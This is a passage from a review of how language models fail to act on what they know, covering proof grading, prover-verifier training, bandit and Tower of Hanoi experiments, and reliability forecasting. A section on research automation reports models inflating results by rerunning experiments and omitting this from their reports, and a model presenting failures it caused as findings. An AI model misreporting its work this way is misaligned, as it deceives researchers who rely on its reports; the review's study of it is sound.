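The smaller models were also less consistent. When judging the same proof three times, they gave three matching verdicts up to 25 percentage points less often than the frontier models. Higher reasoning effort made the models more consistent but not reliably more accurate, since Gemini did best at low effort.

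Most of the small models' extra errors came from accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes a model restated the faulty step and approved it. At other times it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument and didn't mention the gap.

Naik and colleagues based a test on the second habit. One of their prompts tells the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. They used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to search for more such prompts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Claude Code found 12 prompts that together caught 137 of 140 errors, while the strictest single prompt caught 108.

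This does not mean that the small model was 98% accurate, because a valid proof will often fail if it has to pass 12 suspicious readings. With some of these prompts, the model rejected more than a third of valid proofs. The researchers therefore searched for a second set of prompts for grading, which uses 12 calls to the model and accepts a proof if at least 8 of them approve it. On one of the three collections of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models.

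So the small model could already find many errors that it normally missed, much as a reminder helped models use what they knew about a character's beliefs. But the comparison gives the small model 12 attempts and the frontier model only one. The results also come from olympiad problems, and a small model may not be able to follow more advanced mathematics at all.

The wording of the instructions affected large models too. Instructing GPT-5.2 to check every step strictly made it reject so many valid proofs that its accuracy fell by about 27 points. However, Gonzalez and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts about equally well with or without an instruction to penalise advanced theorems. Instructions on how to read a proof may change a model's judgement more than instructions on what to penalise.

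### Training the prover and the verifier together

Reasoning training normally rewards a model for a correct final answer, which does not seem to be enough to make it a good judge of proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often approve proofs with obvious flaws. When they asked their own prover to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found mistakes.

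They set out to train both abilities, starting from a DeepSeek-V3.2 base model:

1. **Train a verifier.** A model wrote proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503, and mathematicians marked a sample as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned by reinforcement to list a proof's faults and predict the mark. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its mark and the expert's.
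2. **Check the verifier's reasons.** A verifier can earn this reward by inventing a fault in a proof that deserves a low mark for some other reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the mark, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its score.
3. **Train the prover.** The prover writes a proof and then assesses it. The verifier marks the proof, and the prover earns rewards for both the proof and an honest assessment.
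4. **Repeat.** The improved prover makes subtler mistakes, which become new training material for the verifier.

The prover's reward is

reward = 0.76 × verifier's mark + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its reasons

where the accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the two marks. If the reasons are perfect, the reward works out like this:

| Verifier's mark | Prover's own mark | Reward |
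|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that fails still receives some reward if it reports the failure, but the reward is highest if it finds and fixes its mistakes before finishing. This rule depends on the verifier. If the verifier misses a flaw, a prover that reports the flaw receives less reward than one that doesn't.

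Step 4 is meant to keep the ability to check proofs ahead of the ability to write them. As proofs get harder, experts take longer to mark them, so the team had the verifier examine each new proof many times. If enough of its analyses reported faults that the meta-verifier confirmed, the proof got the lowest mark those analyses gave. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof got full marks. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, and in the last two rounds this procedure replaced human marking altogether. The team used extra computation to get better judgements than the verifier could make in one attempt, then trained the verifier on them.

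The finished model both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed all 64 checks. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. On problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

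The experts' marks are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't show how much the honesty reward contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not publish a comparison with a prover trained for just as long without it. Their other evidence is partly circular. For example, the model's proofs of olympiad-level problems improved with up to seven rounds of self-correction, but the project's own verifier marked them.

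Kong and colleagues later trained a grader in a similar way and measured the effect of each step on 94 proofs held out from training. The starting model, Intern-S2-Preview, scored 61.5% overall. Rewarding correct verdicts raised the score to 66.4%, and also rewarding sound reasons raised it to 69.0%. Adding more expert marks and more valid proofs brought it to 79.1%, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort. Targeted training improved grading far more than extra effort did for GPT-5.5. The trained grader's lead could be smaller on new topics, since many of the training proofs addressed the benchmark's own problems.

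Their last step was to run the grader eight times and accept a proof only if it passed every time. The grader then rejected 85.0% of flawed proofs, up from 77.0%, while its acceptance of valid proofs fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight verdicts were independent, only about 19% of valid proofs would have passed all eight times (0.814⁸). The grader must therefore give most proofs the same verdict every time, including most of those it gets wrong. This limits what a model can gain by checking its own work repeatedly, and it makes 64 successful checks weaker evidence than 64 independent ones would be.

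### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can avoid the problem by using a checker that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes every step of a proof in a formal notation, and a small program tests whether each step follows from fixed rules. Confident prose and attractive typesetting don't affect the result, which is the same every time.

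In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned in November that Anthropic's model Claude had helped produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Lean checks a proof's logic mechanically, so nobody had to trust Claude's opinion of its own proof. People still had to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions expressed the original conjecture, but that is much less work than reading the proof.

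In the filtering formula, Lean's acceptance rate for wrong proofs is zero, so every proof that passes is right, even if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. Filtering with Lean also continues to improve results when the model is no better at judging proofs than at writing them.

The drawback is that writing proofs in Lean takes a lot of work. Gonzalez and colleagues give this as a reason why collections of formal proofs stay small, and Naik and colleagues note that software still cannot reliably translate ordinary proofs, which are often ambiguous. Both wrote before the Riemann proof. The work involved probably matters less now that models can help write formal proofs, but it remains an obstacle for the many proofs that exist only in ordinary language.

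### Research and office work

No program can decide whether a chart is clear or an experiment is worth running. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on this kind of work, using 11 tasks based on its own (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff marked the results by the standards they apply to each other. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

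One of the mistakes was a clear failure to check finished work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the unanswered runs as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own token limit had caused them.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference can't improve its work by comparing it with a good example, and it would filter finished work badly.

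Such preferences are hard to interpret. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may rate its own writing above other models' partly because it is better. That explanation doesn't fit Epoch's result, where the human work was better by the staff's standards. But the staff were judging by their own house style, and there is no agreed standard for settling such aesthetic disagreements.

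Automated reviewers of research have similar limits. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one such system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, isn't reliable enough on its own to assess AI-written papers. Reviews that also considered the material behind the papers revealed three types of failure.

A model can notice a problem and still write a misleading report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen. Allowing for the extra time its method took, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable's method brought no improvement.

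Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They had repeated almost identical training runs, so that chance variation would make a useless method look good. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing and for some measurements. Sol's report left them out. Both reports also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect and drew on existing work.

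A better verifier would have helped with Astra's pilot experiment, because the model apparently didn't detect what had gone wrong. It would have helped less here, since both models had already identified the problem and went ahead anyway. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of having a model do the research.

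## Stating the right action and carrying it out

When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 ignored a problem they had noticed in their own research, their results looked better. But models also act against their own conclusions when this lowers their score. Researchers call it the knowing-doing gap when a model states the right action, or a procedure that would produce it, and then does something else.

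### Pressing buttons for rewards

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about choosing under uncertainty. The model chooses among several buttons, often ten. Each press gives a random reward around that button's fixed average, which the model doesn't know. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible, so it has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

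A well-known method called the upper confidence bound (UCB) gives every button a score and always presses the highest. In a published example, the model wrote the score as

score = average reward so far + √(2 × ln(t) / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the model has pressed that button. A rarely pressed button gets a larger bonus, and one that the model has never pressed has an infinite score. The method therefore tries every button once before repeating any.

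The researchers told the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which came out in 2024, to write down the method, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses. They scored each press twice:

- **Knowing.** They recalculated the scores and counted the reasoning as correct if the model's top button matched theirs. Small arithmetic errors did not matter.
- **Doing.** They called the press optimal if the model chose the top button, and greedy if it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried.

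The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When it was, the model made the optimal choice in only 21% of cases and the greedy one in 58%. Elsewhere, the paper reports 89% for correct reasoning and 64% for greedy choices. The 21% and 58% may also be shares of all choices, not just those that followed correct reasoning. Either way, the model failed to make the optimal choice in between 76% and 79% of the cases where its reasoning was correct.

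In the published example, the model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It correctly gave all the other buttons an infinite score and wrote that they were a high priority. Then it pressed green again, because green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

Many of these failures are probably the same one repeated. While any button is untried, the model can get the reasoning right just by noticing that, and every turn it puts off trying the button counts as a new failure. When the researchers made the 27-billion-parameter model try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. This supports that reading, because it shows the model could act on what it had learned about the buttons but was bad at exploring.

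Schmied and colleagues measured the knowing-doing gap at only one size, but they measured two related habits at others:

| Gemma 2 | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons tried out of 10, with written reasoning | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Buttons tried out of 10, without it | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Copies a frequent but inferior choice from its history | up to 96% | not given | 14% |

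Increasing model size nearly eliminated the tendency to copy whatever appeared most often in the history. Exploration improved much less, with no further gains beyond 9 billion parameters.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers then trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning. At each step, a model wrote a short chain of thought and chose a button. The training reinforced the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. A response without a valid choice received a 5-point penalty.

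Both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The smaller one also explored more, and the share of the ten buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. When its history repeated one button up to ten times, it copied that button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still copied much more often after many repetitions. Adding 1 point during training for each new button tried further raised the share of buttons tried, from 50% to 70%.

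Schmied and colleagues conclude that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the test comparing reasoning with action after training, and the model they had tested was not one of those they trained. They showed that training improved the models' actions. It might also have improved their reasoning, in which case the gap between the two could have stayed the same.

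Without written reasoning, the trained 2-billion-parameter model only just matched an untrained one that could reason. Doubling the model's reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought it up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter model. Models that learned by imitating UCB's choices, rather than by reinforcement learning, did about as well as UCB whether or not the examples included the calculations, so a model can learn to act correctly here without stating why.

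The method also worked on film recommendation and tic-tac-toe. When recommending films to users based on descriptions, the 2-billion-parameter model improved with training from roughly random performance to about the level of a UCB-style method. In tic-tac-toe, a win scored 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Training raised the model's average score from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent, and from −0.95 to 0 against a near-perfect one. When the prompt did not list the legal moves, the average score against the random opponent reached only 0.45.

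However, the researchers trained a model separately for each task and did not test whether a model trained on buttons plays better tic-tac-toe. We therefore know that the method works on more than one task, but not whether improvement on one task transfers to another.

*PaperGuide* (2026) provides weak evidence that practice at one kind of task helps a model follow its reasoning in another. Its 7-billion-parameter model, trained to read scientific papers, took a similar test with three buttons. When its reasoning was correct, it chose the right button 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. But both models rarely reasoned correctly (16.5% and 13.7% of the time), and guessing among three buttons would be right a third of the time.

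### A supplied algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi

A bandit problem requires one decision at a time. In a longer procedure, a model can have every step and still not reach the end. The best-known example comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers used the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution for n disks is short to state:

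1. Move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 smaller disks on top of it.

Steps 1 and 3 apply the same procedure to a smaller stack. The full procedure takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and o3-mini, with 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. The thinking models solved larger puzzles than their non-thinking counterparts, but they began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon failed every attempt. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left.

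Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same problem size. The researchers found this surprising because following a method should take much less work than discovering one.

### Which findings survive the replies

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days with three main objections:

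- **Output limits.** At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need 82,000, more than the limit. Models asked to list thousands of moves sometimes also stop deliberately and write that the pattern continues.
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** In another of the puzzles, pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, yet the researchers had marked every attempt as a failure.
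- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials.

The second objection was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The smaller cases still support their conclusion, since most models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

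Output limits can't explain the failures at eight disks either, since 255 moves take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models end their answers early even when they have room to continue. But stopping early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 with eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models writing out complete Hanoi solutions never had their answers cut off.

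*BeyondBench* (2025) gives a clear example of this failure. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then moved disk 5 onto a smaller disk. It continued with invalid moves and stated at line 63 that all the disks had reached their destination, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

The result of supplying the algorithm is harder to interpret. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so the prompt probably gave the models no information they didn't already have. Shojaee and colleagues answer this objection with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap sides, and again supplying the algorithm did not help. However, the algorithm they published for it is a search that tries possible moves and backtracks when they fail. Following it by hand could take far more steps than the solution itself. The checkers result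 is therefore weak evidence about whether models can carry out a simple procedure.

A gap remains between stating a method and carrying it out. Models from the first half of 2025 could write the Tower of Hanoi procedure as a program but couldn't reliably carry it out themselves for a few hundred moves. The program is weak evidence of understanding, since their training data probably contains many copies of it. Running such a program outside the model is still a good practical remedy, and *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends it as a way around the knowing-doing gap.

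### Small errors over many steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that models fail at long tasks mainly because they make mistakes in execution, even when they have the right plan. Small errors at each step add up quickly over a long task.

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing two steps is p × p, and the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. To find the length that the model completes half the time, set pⁿ = ½ and take logarithms:

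n = ln(½) / ln(p)

For p close to 1, this is approximately 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

The improvement from 99% to 99.5% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can finish. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of tasks that models can finish is still growing fast, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

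The same formula helps explain the Hanoi collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which is what we would expect from a model that gets 99.3% of moves right. At that constant rate, it would solve 43% of puzzles with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. Adding three disks can therefore take a model from succeeding often to almost never, even if its accuracy on each move stays the same.

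This explanation can't be complete, because the error rate is not constant across puzzle sizes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would give about the same number of correct moves in both. Something about the larger puzzle evidently makes the model less accurate from early on.

### Execution without planning or recall

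To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that gives the model all the knowledge and the plan it needs. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

The tests covered four sizes of Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three of Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion), all without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, lost the correct total within 15 turns in half of its attempts. That result corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn, well below the model's accuracy on the first turn.

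Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the benefit did not seem to level off. Larger models are more reliable at using the information they are given. The usual explanation for the benefits of size, that a larger model can store more knowledge, doesn't account for this. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a law to the trend because they had at most four sizes in a family.

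Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. The decline could have come from the length of the conversation alone, or the model's earlier mistakes in the conversation might have led it to make more.

To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Both causes lowered accuracy, but size helped with only one. The largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as errors became more common.

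Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that copied frequent choices from its history may have had a related problem, but scale greatly reduced the copying.

Thinking solved the problem for Qwen3 models, which were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their history was right or entirely wrong. The researchers give two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or the models may benefit from starting each turn afresh, since their earlier reasoning is no longer in the prompt. Models without thinking also did better when they could see only their most recent turns, which supports the second explanation. Prompting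 a model to reason step by step or to check its earlier answers did not remove the effect.

The team also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models managed more than about six, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100. V3 and R1 share a base, but most of this contrast may come from writing out the steps, since V3 also improved a lot when it could do so. These were the results for four other thinking models, with the error rate that each would imply if steps were independent:

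| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

By this estimate, all four were more than 99.8% accurate per step, so a test of single steps could hardly have distinguished them. These scores date from 2025, and adding numbers from a list is far simpler than most real work. Self-conditioning seems to occur in real tasks too. When the researchers read logs of failed agents, they judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled it. Those judgements are subjective, and an agent may repeat a mistake for reasons other than that the first one was in its context.

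### Steps a model always gets wrong

Errors aren't independent when a model self-conditions, and this makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. Self-correction makes them easier than predicted, because an error that the model corrects doesn't end the task. Errors that cluster on particular steps are a third problem for the formula.

Suppose a model always gets 194 steps of a 195-step task right but fails the remaining one nine times out of ten. Its average accuracy per step is 99.5%, so the formula would predict that it completes the task about 40% of the time, when it actually does so 10% of the time.

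In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this pattern in the checkers puzzle. Unlike Shojaee and colleagues, they supplied the optimal strategy for both this puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi. They also asked for each move in a separate prompt that showed only the current position, so the model could not see earlier mistakes. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. On the checkers puzzle, it made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time.

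This difference determines whether voting helps. If a model is right 92% of the time, it can answer the same question several times and go with the most common answer. On a move that it usually gets wrong, the most common answer is the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé had the models vote on each move until one answer led by three. These are GPT-5.2's success rates in per cent, at low reasoning effort:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Voting and looking ahead |
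|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers but almost always solved the one with 16, which takes more moves. A few moves that the model consistently gets wrong can explain this result better than the number of moves, which can't account for it.

The last column shows Pushkin and Abbé's remedy. When the answers for a move disagree, the model plays out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then votes on what those sequences contain. A bad move often leads to an obvious problem soon afterwards, which gives the model a chance to correct it. The hard moves also differed between models, so a second model might catch many of the errors. Neither remedy changes the model's parameters. As with reminders about what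 a character knows, the model already had part of the ability, but the ordinary prompt did not bring it out.

### Agents that read correctly and choose wrongly

An agent in real use has to work out the situation for itself before it acts. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested how often agents understand a situation but still choose the wrong action, using 19,663 situations from text-based games, customer service, web browsing and other tasks. In separate prompts, a model answered factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action had worked, and chose the next action from a list.

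Most of the 18 systems were fast models that pick an option without writing anything. The exception was OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol. These are some of the October 2026 results, in per cent:

| System | All facts right | Wrong action when all facts were right | Wrong action when a fact was wrong | Share of wrong actions with all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking off | 64 | 37 | 53 | 56 |
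| JEV, a fast commercial model | 83 | 21 | 38 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking off | 89 | 17 | 32 | 81 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort | 94 | 11 | 30 | 85 |

The third column shows how often a model acts wrongly after reading a situation correctly. This rate falls from 37% to 11%, so by this measure the stronger models are better at acting on what they know. The researchers emphasise the last column, the share of wrong actions that follow a correct reading, and conclude that acting wrongly after reading correctly is the characteristic failure of strong models. But that share has to rise as misreadings become rare. GPT-6.1 reads 94% of situations correctly, so if misreading had no effect on its choices, 94% of its wrong actions would follow a correct reading.

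GPT-6.1's true rate is probably lower than 11%. Exact checks of three games showed that 34%, 64% and 96% of the "wrong" actions it took after reading the facts correctly were as good as the official answer. In customer service, it often replied to the customer instead of making a change that the customer had just confirmed, and the scoring counts this caution as an error.

Even an 11% failure rate would end half of all runs within about six decisions if every error were fatal. In the games, though, many of the fast models' errors added at most one extra step, so the simple formula again overestimates failure. The study tested single decisions, so it didn't measure how often whole runs fail.

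A wrong action in these situations may also mean that the questions left out something important. The researchers therefore created 1,200 situations in which the facts determine the right action. Given four numbered rules, the model must apply the first one whose condition holds, using facts it has to find in a record of earlier events. JEV answered almost every question about the facts correctly. It also chose the right action every time when it saw only a list of the facts, but only 79% of the time when it had to work from the record. In half of its 251 errors, it skipped the right rule and applied a later one whose condition also held. In most of the others, it acted on a true fact that had nothing to do with the rules.

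GPT-6.1 scored 93% from the record, and it had answered all the relevant questions correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors. It rarely failed to apply a rule to facts it knew, and most of its errors came from misreading. Gemma 4 did even better with thinking off, scoring 99%, so GPT-6.1's high score may not be due to its reasoning. No pair of models in the study isolates the effect of reasoning training.

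Giving JEV its own answers about the facts raised its score from 79% to 97%, and letting a short program apply the rules to those answers raised it to 99.6%. Using a program this way, like running the Hanoi procedure outside the model, requires someone to be able to write the rules down. In a household game without such rules, giving JEV its own answers about the facts raised its score by only 5 points. In 37% of its errors there, JEV had the facts right and could name the correct next goal when asked separately, but chose an action that didn't pursue it.

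A model can also be better at choosing actions than at stating goals. GPT-6.1 chose the right action in 95% of these household situations but named the next goal as the researchers defined it in only 35%. A model may act well without following the steps people would use to explain the action, so a wrong statement doesn't prove that it can't act correctly.

Policies are a more worrying case for anyone who wants an agent to follow instructions. Li, Krishnan and Padman edited a single field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. JEV and three other fast systems answered every question about the edited records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases, depending on the system. The best fast system did so in 72%. The researchers did not report this comparison for GPT-6.1.

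*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that write out their reasoning as they move through simple grid worlds. The agents often had more reliable information about their position and the value of each move than their actions reflected. When the researchers gave an agent the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision and forced it to choose, its action followed that reasoning. So the written reasoning influences what these agents do, whereas Gemma 2 mostly ignored its calculation in the button game.

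## What the gaps imply for forecasts of reliability

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model often has little more than a benchmark score to go on. To turn the score into a forecast of how the model will do in use, they have to assume that:

1. the test questions resemble the ones users will ask
2. a model that succeeds at the tested task will also succeed at the task users need
3. a model that succeeds once will succeed again
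4. nothing outside the model changes the result, for example by catching its mistakes

When there is a gap between the tested task and the one users need, a model's score on the first doesn't directly predict its performance on the second. A forecaster who knows the size of the gap can correct for it, but still can't tell from the corrected figure whether a model that succeeds once will succeed again.

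### Two ways to fail one time in five

Suppose a model can explain 95% of the concepts in a field but fails to apply 20% of those. If it also can't apply any concept that it can't explain, it can apply 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the concepts. A forecast based only on its explanations would be 19 percentage points too high.

Two very different models could both score 76%. One fails at random, so each use of an explained concept has an 80% chance of success. The other always fails on the same concepts, so four in five explained concepts are dependable and the rest never work. The table shows what happens when each model uses an explained concept:

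| | Random failures | Always the same concepts |
|---|---|---|
| One use succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| Five uses of the same concept all succeed | 33% | 80% |
| At least one of five uses succeeds | 99.97% | 80% |
| Most of five answers are right | 94% | 80% |
| Next use succeeds, if one test use did | 80% | 100% |

Repetition works well against random failures. Asking five times and taking the most common answer raises accuracy from 80% to 94%, and asking 11 times raises it to about 99%. Repetition doesn't help if a model always fails on the same concepts, but testing each concept once would find them, and users could then avoid them. If a model fails at random, passing one such test is very little evidence that it will pass again.

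The forecasts also differ, but only when a job uses the same concept repeatedly. A job that needs five different explained concepts has about a 33% chance of success with either model, unless the user knows which concepts to avoid.

### Running the same task several times

Researchers run each task several times to see which pattern a real model follows. They report how many tasks the model solves at least once and how many it solves every time. The two figures are equal if the model always fails on the same tasks, and they differ more as its failures become more random.

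Most models fail partly at random and partly on the same tasks each time. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model completed 81.6% of simulated retail customer-service tasks on a single try and 56.1% on four tries in a row. The second figure would have been 44% (0.816⁴) if every try had the same independent chance of failure, and 81.6% if the model had always failed on the same tasks.

Some failures are so common across models that switching to another doesn't help. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight models from the Claude and GPT families on 100 commonsense questions, each with a trap. All eight got the same three questions wrong and the same ten right in every run.

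Programming seems to produce more random failures. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 17 engineering simulation tasks. Running in a simple agent program, Claude Opus 5 solved 96.5% of tasks at least once in three tries but only 77.1% all three times, so it failed at least once on about a fifth of the tasks it could solve. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a harder set of coding tasks, the share of tasks solved every time was a third to a half of the share solved at least once.

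### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to questions that are easy for people. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The final test has 136 sets of four questions, and more than half of them include images.

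Eighteen models answered each question six times. The results were used to calculate how often a model would get a full set of 16 answers right if it answered each of a question's four versions four times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but on average they passed only 86% of the sets.

That drop is much smaller than random failures would cause. The table compares the measured results with two simple forecasts based on single-try accuracy. The first treats all 16 answers as independent. The second assumes that a model answers a given version of a question either always or never correctly, so that only the four versions are independent. All figures are in per cent.

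| Model | Single try | Forecast if every answer is independent | Forecast if each question always or never works | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 70 | 91 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 49 | 84 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 23 | 69 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 1 | 31 | 25.6 |

The second forecast is within seven points for all four models, while the first is off by more than 20. On these questions, failures mostly persist when a model sees exactly the same question again. This is especially true of Astra, which answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% all four times, so retrying would barely help it. Weaker models are less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 83.6% correctly at least once and 52.6% all four times.

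Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they solve nearly every set at least once in 16 tries. This overstates Astra's ability, because getting three versions right does not show that it could answer the fourth, and it failed every try on about 2% of questions.

The failures often affect one version of a question rather than a whole concept. Among the 12 best models, most sets with any failure had just one troublesome version. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong answers in that set. A model that passes one test of a concept may therefore still fail another. Rewording a question might help more than repeating it, but the study did not test this.

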